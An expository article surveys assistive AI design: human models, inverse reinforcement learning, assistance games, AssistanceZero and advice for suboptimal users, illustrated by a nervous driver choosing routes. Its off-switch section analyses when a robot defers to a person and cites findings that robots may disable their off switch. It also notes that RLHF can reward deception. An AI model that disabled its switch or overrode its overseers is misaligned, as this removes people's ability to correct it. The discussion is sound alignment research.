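# Assistive AI that models people's values and mistakes instead of assuming a fixed reward

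## What an assistant assumes about the person it helps

Assistive AI systems help people with tasks they still carry out themselves. A navigation app proposes a route, and a driver drives it. A chess program suggests a move, and the player has to play on from the resulting position. The designers of such a system must make assumptions about what the person wants, because that determines what counts as help. They must also make assumptions about how the person behaves, because the help takes effect only through the person's actions. An assumption about how someone's actions depend on their goals is called a *human model*, and every such assistant has one, even if its designers never wrote it down.

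The simplest way to design an assistant is to fix a goal in advance and assume that the person will pursue it almost perfectly. Many systems are built this way, and their help can become harmful as a result. One example is a navigation app for a nervous driver. In *Determining how individuals manage their driving anxiety*, a study of anxious drivers, many participants planned their route beforehand to calm themselves, and one now uses an app to look for the best route before going anywhere. It is harder than it seems to define the best route for that person.

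### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose the driver is going to a clinic. At a fork near her home, she can choose the back streets, which are easy and take 15 minutes, or the avenue, which reaches a junction without traffic lights in 4 minutes. If she turns left there, across oncoming traffic, she reaches the clinic in another 6 minutes. If she drives straight on, she has to loop back and needs another 20 minutes to get there. Without help, she makes the turn one time in four.

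Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to earn reward over time, has standard terms for this. A *state* is the current situation, here the stretch of road she is on. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as turning left. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state, and hers includes turning left one time in four. A *reward function* scores each state or action by how good it is for the person. For now, the reward is −1 for every minute on the road, so a higher total means a shorter trip.

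The *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a state onward. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, a study of chess advice, write it for a task of $T$ steps as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right],$$

where $s$ is the starting state, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the policy $\pi$ picks all the actions. A companion quantity, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the reward for taking action $a$ now plus the expected value of the state that comes next.

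The superscript $\pi$ is easy to skip over, and most of the trouble starts there. If the best action follows, the junction is worth −6. If the driver's usual actions follow, it is worth 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × (−20) = −16.5. The road and the reward are the same in both sums, and the answers differ by more than ten minutes. The difference carries back to the fork:

| Choice at the fork | Value if the best actions follow | Value if her usual actions follow |
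|---|---|---|
| Avenue | −10 | −20.5 |
| Back streets | −15 | −15 |

An app that ranks routes by the middle column sends her down the avenue, which will take her on average five and a half minutes longer than the back streets. The avenue is better only if she makes the turn more than about 64% of the time. The right-hand column also assumes that the app gives no further help at the junction. A well-timed prompt could help her make the turn more often.

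### Three assumptions that all go by the name "fixed"

People who object to a "fixed reward" may mean any of three assumptions, and correcting one leaves the others in place.

A designer may write the reward by hand. The navigation app Waze has a switch for drivers like the one in the example, and its *Avoid difficult intersections* help page lists two settings, Always and Never. The feature launched in Los Angeles in 2016, on by default. Korosec (2016), in *Google's Waze Is Helping Drivers Avoid Left-Hand Turns*, noted that avoiding left turns can mean more right turns and a longer commute. Drivers differ in how many extra minutes they would accept for a calm trip, and a two-position switch can't represent that. A hand-written reward like this has the wrong objective from the start. Specialists make the same mistake. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous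 Driving*, ran eight simple sanity checks on published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

A system may instead learn the reward from people and then keep it fixed. Google researchers did this for most of the world's roads in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). They fitted a reward for every road segment to about 110 million recorded trips, then stored the rewards in a database for later route requests. On test drives, the route with the highest learned reward matched the driver's actual route exactly in 50% of cases, compared with 43% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties and 39% for the plain fastest route. The learned reward therefore predicted drivers' choices better than the hand-tuned one, but the score does not measure whether the drivers chose well. The researchers acknowledge that, even after they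 filtered out poor routes, the system will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what users really prefer.

A reward that is learned once and then frozen becomes outdated when the person changes. A driver who has practised the left turn all summer still gets the route that suited her in spring. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) measured this kind of decay in models trained on people's earlier answers. In one group of participants, the models made more errors the more questions had passed since training. The trend was clear for three of the four training sessions and just short of statistical significance for the other. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that a learned reward can also be exploited, when the system being trained finds ways to raise its score without doing what people wanted. A common safeguard penalises the system for departing from a trusted earlier policy, which limits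 the drift but doesn't correct the reward.

The last assumption is that the person will act optimally from now on. Designers may have the right reward and keep it up to date, and still build this assumption into the value function. The middle column of the table is computed this way, and its advice fails even though the driver in that example cares only about minutes. Narayanan and colleagues describe the same failure in chess, where a strong engine rates moves as if perfect play will follow, so its top-rated move may lead a weaker player into a position too hard to handle. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) names the two kinds of advice. *Task-optimal* assistance would be best if the person followed it perfectly from then on. *User-optimal* assistance is best given how this person will respond and continue. For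 the nervous driver, the avenue is task-optimal and the back streets are user-optimal.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The idea goes back to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on control theory, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned it into procedures that a computer could run. They also encountered a persistent problem with the method, which they call degeneracy, in which many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

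Ambiguity about a person's reward does more damage when the same behavior could be either a mistake or the right choice. Suppose a driver always goes straight on at the junction, which takes 20 minutes, when turning left would take 6. If her reward counts only minutes, she is making a mistake that adds 14 minutes to each trip. If her reward also counts her dislike of the left turn as equal to 15 minutes, turning left is equivalent to 21 minutes, and she is right to go straight on. A recording of her trips would look identical in both cases. Practical methods, including those in the Google Maps work, add a constraint that singles out one reward. This makes the calculation possible, but it is not evidence that the reward is hers.

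An inverse method therefore needs a human model to link rewards to behaviour. The original one was plain optimality: whatever the person did was the best thing to do. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms still assume either that or one of two noisy versions of it. The more common noisy version is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

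$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a')\right)}$$

Here $Q^{*}$ is the value of an action if the best actions follow, and the sum runs over all the person's available actions. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person approaches always picking the best action.

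At the fork, the avenue has $Q^{*} = -10$ and the back streets have $Q^{*} = -15$. With a low parameter, $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the avenue a probability of exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−1.5)) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.223), or about 62%. With $\beta = 1$, the probability is 99.3%. The meaning of $\beta$ depends on the units of reward. If time is counted in half-minutes, $\beta$ has to halve to give the same predictions. The formula also brings back the as-if-optimal assumption, now as a claim about the driver's thinking. Because it contains $Q^{*}$, it treats her as someone who judges the avenue expecting to make the left turn later.

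With only two options, the formula reduces to a logistic curve in $\beta$ times the difference between their rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, uses the same curve to learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of outputs. The usual version sets $\beta$ to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a constant $\beta$ treats every departure from a person's true preference as uniform random noise, whereas many human errors follow a pattern.

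The nervous driver goes straight three times in four, although that takes 14 minutes longer than turning. Under Boltzmann rationality, a person is never more likely to choose the worse action, so no value of $\beta$ from zero upward can explain her choices by travel time alone. An assistant with a Boltzmann model can explain them only by concluding that she dislikes the turn. The strength of the dislike it infers depends on the value of $\beta$ that its designers happened to choose. At $\beta = 0.1$ the dislike is equivalent to about 25 minutes of travel time, and at $\beta = 1$ to about 15.

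The driver may dislike the turn that much, or she may want to save the time but panic when she sees oncoming cars. If she avoids the turn because she panics, her behaviour is *systematically suboptimal*, meaning that it departs from the best choice in a consistent pattern. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) catalogue such patterns as changes to the equation that an ideal planner would solve. For example, a short-sighted person gives later rewards too little weight, and an overconfident person overestimates their control over chance events. The app should always keep the driver away from the turn if she dislikes it, but it might do better to coach her through it if she panics.

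### Situated expertise

Besides having wishes and making errors, the driver also knows things. *Situated expertise* is what a person knows from being in the situation, including facts that no dataset recorded. The Google Maps researchers found an example in Nottingham, England. The map data marked a useful stretch of road as private property because it had a gate, so the routing system sent people on a long, narrow detour, even though the gate is never closed. A version of the model with a separate adjustable reward for every road segment eventually corrected the error from recorded trips. Until then, a system that relied on the map would have treated a driver's choice to ignore the app and go through the gate as a mistake.

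Local drivers seem to trust their own knowledge. *Driving with Guidance* (2023) cites earlier research in which drivers complied less with route guidance the more familiar they were with the roads. Ignoring guidance is weak evidence of expertise, though. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) reviews tracking studies in which many drivers did not take the recommended optimal route, but the researchers could not tell whether those drivers had been following a navigation system.

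Professionals who work with a predictive tool are in the same position as the Nottingham driver. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes college advisors who learn about students' interests, struggles and personalities in regular meetings, while their tools use only administrative records. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a test for whether an expert's judgement carries information about the outcome that isn't in the algorithm's inputs, and applies it to emergency physicians who assess patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. An expert can pass this test and still be less accurate overall than the algorithm.

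### Four views and four questions

Researchers have proposed four replacements for the fixed reward and the near-optimal person.

- **A fixed but hidden goal.** The person has a stable reward that the assistant does not know at first, and the assistant should stay uncertain about it and learn it from the person, an arrangement that theorists call an assistance game.
- **Planning around mistakes.** The assistant should predict what this person will really do next and give the advice that works out best on that prediction.
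- **Widening options.** The assistant should leave the person's reward alone and increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much someone's actions can influence what happens next.
- **Values that are not a fixed function.** People's values shift and take shape as they live and choose, so no single reward function is there for an assistant to find.

Four questions divide these views.

- Can an assistant that sees only behaviour tell a person's values apart from that person's mistakes?
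- Do people get better results when an assistant adapts to their mistakes than when it recommends the best action outright?
- When does the person on the spot know more than the learned policy, so that the system should hand the decision over?
- What happens to people's skills, habits and values after a long time with an assistant that adapts to them?

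## The case for inferring a fixed but hidden goal

The app that guides the nervous driver cannot tell at first whether she dislikes the left turn or would gladly make it to save time. A conventional design assumes one answer and computes the best route for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues argue that the app should treat both answers as possible and use her behaviour to decide between them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states this idea as three principles for AI systems in general. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

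### One reward that only one player knows

An *assistance game* has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same environment and earn the same reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the quantity that both players try to maximise as

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right], \quad \text{where } r_t = R(s_t, h_t, m_t; \theta).$$

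The reward at each step depends on the state $s_t$, the person's action $h_t$ and the assistant's action $m_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *reward parameters* $\theta$ describe what the person wants, such as a dish to cook or a set of tests that a program should pass. The person sees $\theta$ at the start, but the assistant has only a prior, meaning a probability for each value that $\theta$ might take. The person's policy $\pi_H$ (H for human) can therefore depend on $\theta$, while the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ (R for robot) can depend only on the states and actions so far.

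The driver's trip shows why this gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose she can make the left turn whenever she wants, and the app gives even odds to two values of $\theta$: she cares only about travel time, or she also dislikes the turn as much as 15 minutes of driving. If she doesn't mind the turn, the avenue is worth −10. If she does, she will go straight on and loop back, and the avenue is worth −24. The back streets are worth −15 in both cases. An app that has to choose at once compares the averages, −17 and −15, and picks the back streets. An app that can ask first sends her down the avenue if she doesn't mind the turn and along the back streets if she does, for an average of −12.5. Asking is therefore worth two and a half minutes of driving to her, so the app should ask unless the question annoys her more than that.

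Uncertainty about a person's goal helps an app when it can learn more from her words and actions. If it couldn't learn more, it would just go by the averages, and if it were already certain, it would gain nothing by asking. Watching her drive can serve the same purpose as asking her a question.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with RLHF, the training of chatbots on raters' preferences. RLHF can reward deception because raters can be fooled, and it discourages clarifying questions because it usually scores one response at a time. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's hidden goal $\theta$ and not on their approval, so fooling them brings no reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites an experiment in which neural networks trained on such a game learned strategies for seeking information and answering questions,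 though their designers had set neither as an objective.

### From hidden goals to teaching

The idea began with software for everyday chores. Fern and colleagues published a first version in 2007, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues gave the fullest account in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). They model a person who picks a goal from a known list and works towards it. The assistant sees every action but not the goal, and at each turn it may help or do nothing. The person's policy "need not be optimal in any sense", so the framework allowed for mistakes from the start, provided the assistant had a model of them.

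One of their tests used 810 logged requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. An existing program guessed the destination once and offered three shortcuts. The new assistant guessed again whenever the user passed over its suggestions, since a refusal is also evidence about the goal. In simulation, it required an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for the existing program. In a cooking game with eight recipes, twelve graduate students needed 64% fewer actions with one version of the assistant. A more cautious version, which waited until one dish was much more likely than the others, reduced the number of actions by 54%.

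Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, acting the same way whether or not an assistant is watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead modeled the person as a player in a game with the robot. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for such teaching, since it assumes that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible.

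Their example is a small office-supplies business. A person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if the robot assumes she is choosing only for the value of her own two items, it will infer from two staples that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. She does better by making one of each for every $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas if she were working alone she would do so only at exactly 0.5.

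Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. The robot inferred rewards better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. An algorithm generated both kinds, so the result shows that teaching helps the robot learn, but not that people teach this way. The best pair of policies also depends on the person and robot agreeing on a convention beforehand, which the researchers call "clearly infeasible in reality".

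### The off switch

Accepting correction follows from the same reasoning. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can bypass the person and act, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Going ahead yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting for a person who never errs yields 0.6, because the good action goes through and the bad one is stopped. If she makes the wrong call with probability $e$, whichever kind of action it is, waiting yields

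$$0.6\,(1-e) - 0.4\,e = 0.6 - e.$$

Deferring beats acting alone when this exceeds 0.2, so $e$ has to be below 0.4.

That threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, going ahead yields $2p - 1$, and waiting for a person who errs with probability $e$ yields $p - e$. Waiting is better when $e < 1 - p$, so at these equal stakes the robot should defer to anyone who errs less often than it would. A robot that is 99% sure should defer only to a person who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. A robot that is certain of the reward has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational person, though such a person never gives the robot a reason to disable the switch, however confident it is.

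We can calculate $e$ from Boltzmann rationality. The person chooses between an action worth +1 or −1 and a shutdown worth 0, so the options differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, she errs 27% of the time and waiting yields 0.33, so the robot should wait. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises her error rate to 47.5% and reduces the yield from waiting to 0.125, so the robot should act. Larger stakes would make her more reliable, since the formula makes errors most likely when the options are close in value.

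Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\pi'(U)\right] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{correction}).$$

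A correction here means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the expected loss if she did so at random. The first term offsets that loss and grows with the robot's uncertainty and with $\pi'(U)$, the rate at which she becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. If her choices don't depend on an action's value, the first term is zero and waiting has no advantage.

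The formula also shows when a machine should not defer. The researchers describe an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers can't solve this by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had many actions to choose from.

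*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version of the game where the person first communicates a preference to the robot. If the person is only boundedly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch, and a robot with uncertainty still might. The original game also assumes the robot can learn about the reward only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

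### AssistanceZero

For most of a decade, nobody could solve assistance games of realistic size, because the assistant has to plan over its possible beliefs about $\theta$ as well as over states of the world. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. Even so, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, researchers could handle only problems with fewer than 20 possible goals.

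Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant can see the building site but not the plan. Each position in the site's 11 by 10 by 10 grid holds one of ten block types, including air, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the site closer to the plan and −1 if it doesn't. A block that is right with probability 0.6 is therefore worth 0.2 on average, as in the off-switch example, and the assistant may do better to wait until the person's next few moves reveal more of the plan. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging a foundation, while knowing very little of the plan, but it needs to know a great deal to add the final decorations.

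The team first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error, but the resulting assistant built essentially none of the house. Early in training the assistant knows nothing about houses, so most of the blocks it places are wrong, and it learns mainly to leave blocks alone. The shared reward also rises and falls with the person's actions, which hides the effect of the assistant's own. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, together with extra training on placing the right blocks, raised its share to 7%. The researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because it might reward the assistant for stopping the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

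AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. That requires knowing what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero has to estimate them. A neural network reads the history so far and produces four outputs, which engineers call heads:

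- a policy head, which proposes actions for the assistant;
- a value head, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- a reward head, which gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
- a human-action head, which predicts what the person will do next.

Each simulated step begins with an assistant action that looks valuable or that the search has rarely tried. The program draws a human action from the fourth head, updates the state of the site, and scores the step by averaging over the possible goals predicted by the reward head. When the simulation reaches a state it has not visited before, the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the program passes the result back along the path to update its estimates. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search chose most often.

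The policy head is then trained to match the choices the search made, and the other heads are trained to predict what actually happened, including the true plan, which the program can look up during training. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned the search off after training, so its advantage over PPO came from better learning rather than extra computation during use.

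### Which model of the person to train with

In such an experiment, a human model simulates the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight of these models. They trained two to maximise reward, one with AlphaZero and the other with a form of PPO that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three others learned to imitate people from recordings of 18 building sessions by five participants. The last three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with tree search, so that the model would act like a person but also make progress. The comparison below includes the best model of each imitation-based kind. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

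| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real participants | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built far faster than people do and predicted their actions far worse. The imitators predicted well but fell behind as their small errors accumulated. Only the combined model worked at a human pace. When the researchers paired each assistant with every human model, the assistants trained on reward-maximising models did worst. This is strong evidence against designing assistants around the assumption that people act near-optimally, and it comes from researchers who favour assistance games.

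The team trained its final assistant, AssistanceZero, with the combined model as the simulated person. That simulated person needed 245 actions alone and 179 with the assistant, and the pair completed slightly more of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced the number only to 241. The test favours AssistanceZero because it used the same simulated person AssistanceZero had trained with. The imitation-trained assistant had learned from about nine recorded sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this task.

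Tests with real people address the first of these worries. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, with no assistant, the imitation-trained assistant, AssistanceZero and an experienced human player. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several liked that when they corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them. With only 16 people the averages are imprecise, but the 90% confidence intervals for AssistanceZero (2.7 to 3.5) and the imitation-trained assistant (1.4 to 2.0) do not overlap.

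### Learning guarantees and one-round assistance

AssistanceZero works in practice but comes with no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simpler game that a person and an assistant repeat over $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Even with only ten preferences, five human actions and five assistant actions, there are about 30 billion such pairs.

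The algorithms run in a practical amount of time because the problem has diminishing returns. Each new signal the assistant understands adds less when the person already has many ways to get what she wants. The players are guaranteed to earn about 63% of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.1 per round. If the players agree on a code beforehand, it grows only like $T^{1/2}$, or 0.01 per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

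The guarantee covers a pair of algorithms, one for the assistant and one for the person. The person has to keep computing a good joint plan from her past preferences and follow her part of it, changing plans only rarely. The assistant also observes the reward after each round, which the original game does not allow. The result shows that efficient learning is possible in principle, but an ordinary user won't behave as it requires.

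Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games in which one action by the person can reveal the goal. They build on *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which had a robot interpret human actions as deliberate hints. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A and places her block at the side.

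A robot that assumes she is a lone expert reasons that she would certainly put her block at the side if she wanted A, and would do so half the time if she wanted B. If its prior for A was 0.2, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. The robot still considers B more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this if the robot's prior for A is below one third, and modeling her as more rational doesn't help. A robot that expects hints also reasons that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, which fits only B, so a block at the side must mean A. She loses nothing by hinting, since the side was a correct place anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games of this kind, which they call *action-separable*, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution and takes no more computation than planning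 with the goal already known.

Their proof assumes a fully rational person who gives hints, and their only test is the block example, without human participants. The assumption that she gives hints matters a great deal. Suppose the prior of 0.2 is accurate but she gives no hints, so she places her block at the side half the time when she wants B. The robot that expects hints then builds the wrong shape in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases, while the simpler robot, which always builds B, is wrong in only 20%.

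### A stable reward and a good human model

All of these results assume that the assistant can discover $\theta$ but not alter it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the reward parameters as "static", and in the model of Fern and colleagues the goal can change only between tasks. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. They prove that learning has fundamental limits if later preferences can depend on what the assistant did earlier. The guarantee does not cover a driver who comes to dread the left turn because her app has kept her away from it for a year. In the Minecraft study, the goal was stable by design, since the experimenters assigned each participant a house and displayed it as a blueprint.

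The assistant also needs a good model of the human, because the same action can mean different things from different people. In the off-switch example, a bad model leads the robot to choose the worse option. If it estimates the person's error rate at 0.1 when it is really 0.5, it waits, expecting a value of 0.5, but gets 0.1, half of what it would have got by acting. If it estimates the rate at 0.5 when it is really 0.1, it acts for a value of 0.2 and overrides someone whose judgement would have been worth 0.5.

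## The case for planning around a person's mistakes

Knowing what the nervous driver wants is not enough to help her. Even if she cares only about travel time, the app should not recommend the avenue, because she usually fails to make the left turn. Researchers who start from this problem take the goal as given and focus on modeling how people respond to advice.

Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *When Suboptimal Rules* (2015), proposing that an adviser should weigh the value of advice by the chance that the person will accept it. In their experiments, people playing two games with counterintuitive solutions did better with slightly wrong advice than with the right answer. Narayanan and colleagues have since tested a related idea on chess players. The rest of the work described here is theory and simulation. Its proofs concern idealised people, and its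 simulated users behave exactly as their designers specified.

### A two-step example

Dieckow and Murena describe a small task in which expert advice does harm. A person first goes left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where right gives a reward of 1 and left gives −1. An expert goes right twice and gets 1. An inexperienced person goes left immediately and gets 0.5, and she would pick at random if she reached the second choice.

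Now add an assistant whose suggestions she accepts with probability $\alpha$. When she doesn't accept, she does what she would have done anyway. Task-optimal assistance suggests going right both times. At the second choice, she goes right if she accepts the suggestion, or if she ignores it and happens to pick right, which gives a probability of $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/2 = (1+\alpha)/2$. Her expected payoff from that point is therefore

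$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2} - \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = \alpha.$$

At the first choice, she either ignores the assistant and takes 0.5 or accepts and moves on to something worth $\alpha$. The whole task is worth

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha\cdot\alpha = \frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ this comes to 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44, less than the 0.5 she earns alone. With $\alpha = 0.8$ it comes to 0.10 + 0.64 = 0.74. Setting the expression equal to 1/2 gives $\alpha^2 = \alpha/2$, so she breaks even when $\alpha$ is 0 or 0.5. The advice therefore makes no difference to someone who never listens and helps someone who listens more than half the time. It hurts people in between, who are persuaded often enough to leave the safe path but not often enough to finish the risky one.

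User-optimal assistance compares the safe 0.5 with $\alpha$, the value of the second choice to this person. It suggests left if $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and right, as the expert would, if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, because she is then likely enough to carry the advice through. She gets 0.5 in the first example and 0.74 in the second.

The same reasoning applies to prompting the driver at the junction. If she follows prompts with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise turns left one time in four, she makes the turn with probability $\alpha + 0.25(1-\alpha)$. The avenue is better if this probability exceeds about 64%, which requires $\alpha$ above about 0.52. If she follows 80% of prompts, the avenue takes her 12.1 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the back streets.

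### Building the person's responses into the plan

Longer tasks have too many possible outcomes to work through by hand. Dieckow and Murena deal with this by treating the person as part of the environment. In an ordinary planning problem, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For an adviser, $a$ is only a suggestion, so the probabilities become

$$T_{\alpha}(s' \mid s, a) = \alpha\, T(s' \mid s, a) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{a'} \pi_H(a' \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a').$$

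The first term covers the case where she accepts the advice, and the second covers the case where she follows her own policy $\pi_H$ and takes some action $a'$. Rewards that depend on the action must be averaged in the same way. A standard planning algorithm can then solve the modified problem, and the solution is the user-optimal advice. In the two-step example with $\alpha = 0.3$, the algorithm works backwards and values the second choice at 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so it suggests left.

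From every state, the person does at least as well with this advice as she would alone, because the assistant could always suggest what she was going to do anyway. This holds only if the assistant has the correct $\pi_H$ and $\alpha$.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) had already developed this construction in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* for professionals, such as doctors, who receive a recommendation and make the final decision themselves. They call $\alpha$ the *adherence level*, and their model does not explain why people deviate. The same advice is optimal whether people deviate at random or an adversary picks the worst moments for them to deviate, as long as the probability of following the advice never drops below $\alpha$.

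Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show how much damage the expert's advice can do. In their example, a doctor's established routine works well, but an algorithm recommends a very slightly better treatment that she isn't used to. If she starts it and then ignores the next recommendation, the patient ends up permanently in a state with a reward of -1 per period instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the routine has a total value of about 98. Following every recommendation would raise that by about 0.1, but following 95% of them would lower it by about 9.2. The loss grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. They prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task where the expert's advice is worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin.

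Such examples show only what can happen. In simulations of two more ordinary tasks, the losses were smaller and depended heavily on what the person did when ignoring the advice. One task was deciding when to repair a machine that wears out. The other was choosing a drug dose for a patient whose illness has five levels of severity, where the expert policy is a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the other three.

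| What the person does unaided | Expert advice is optimal if adherence is at least | Largest loss from giving expert advice anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Never repairs the machine | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Always gives a low dose | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Always gives a medium dose | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Always gives a high dose | 0.20 | close to 0% |

The losses are measured against the best advice for that level of adherence. A designer who knows only that doctors follow the system 60% of the time can't tell whether its recommendations need adjusting, because the expert's advice is fine if the doctors tend to overtreat but not if they tend to undertreat.

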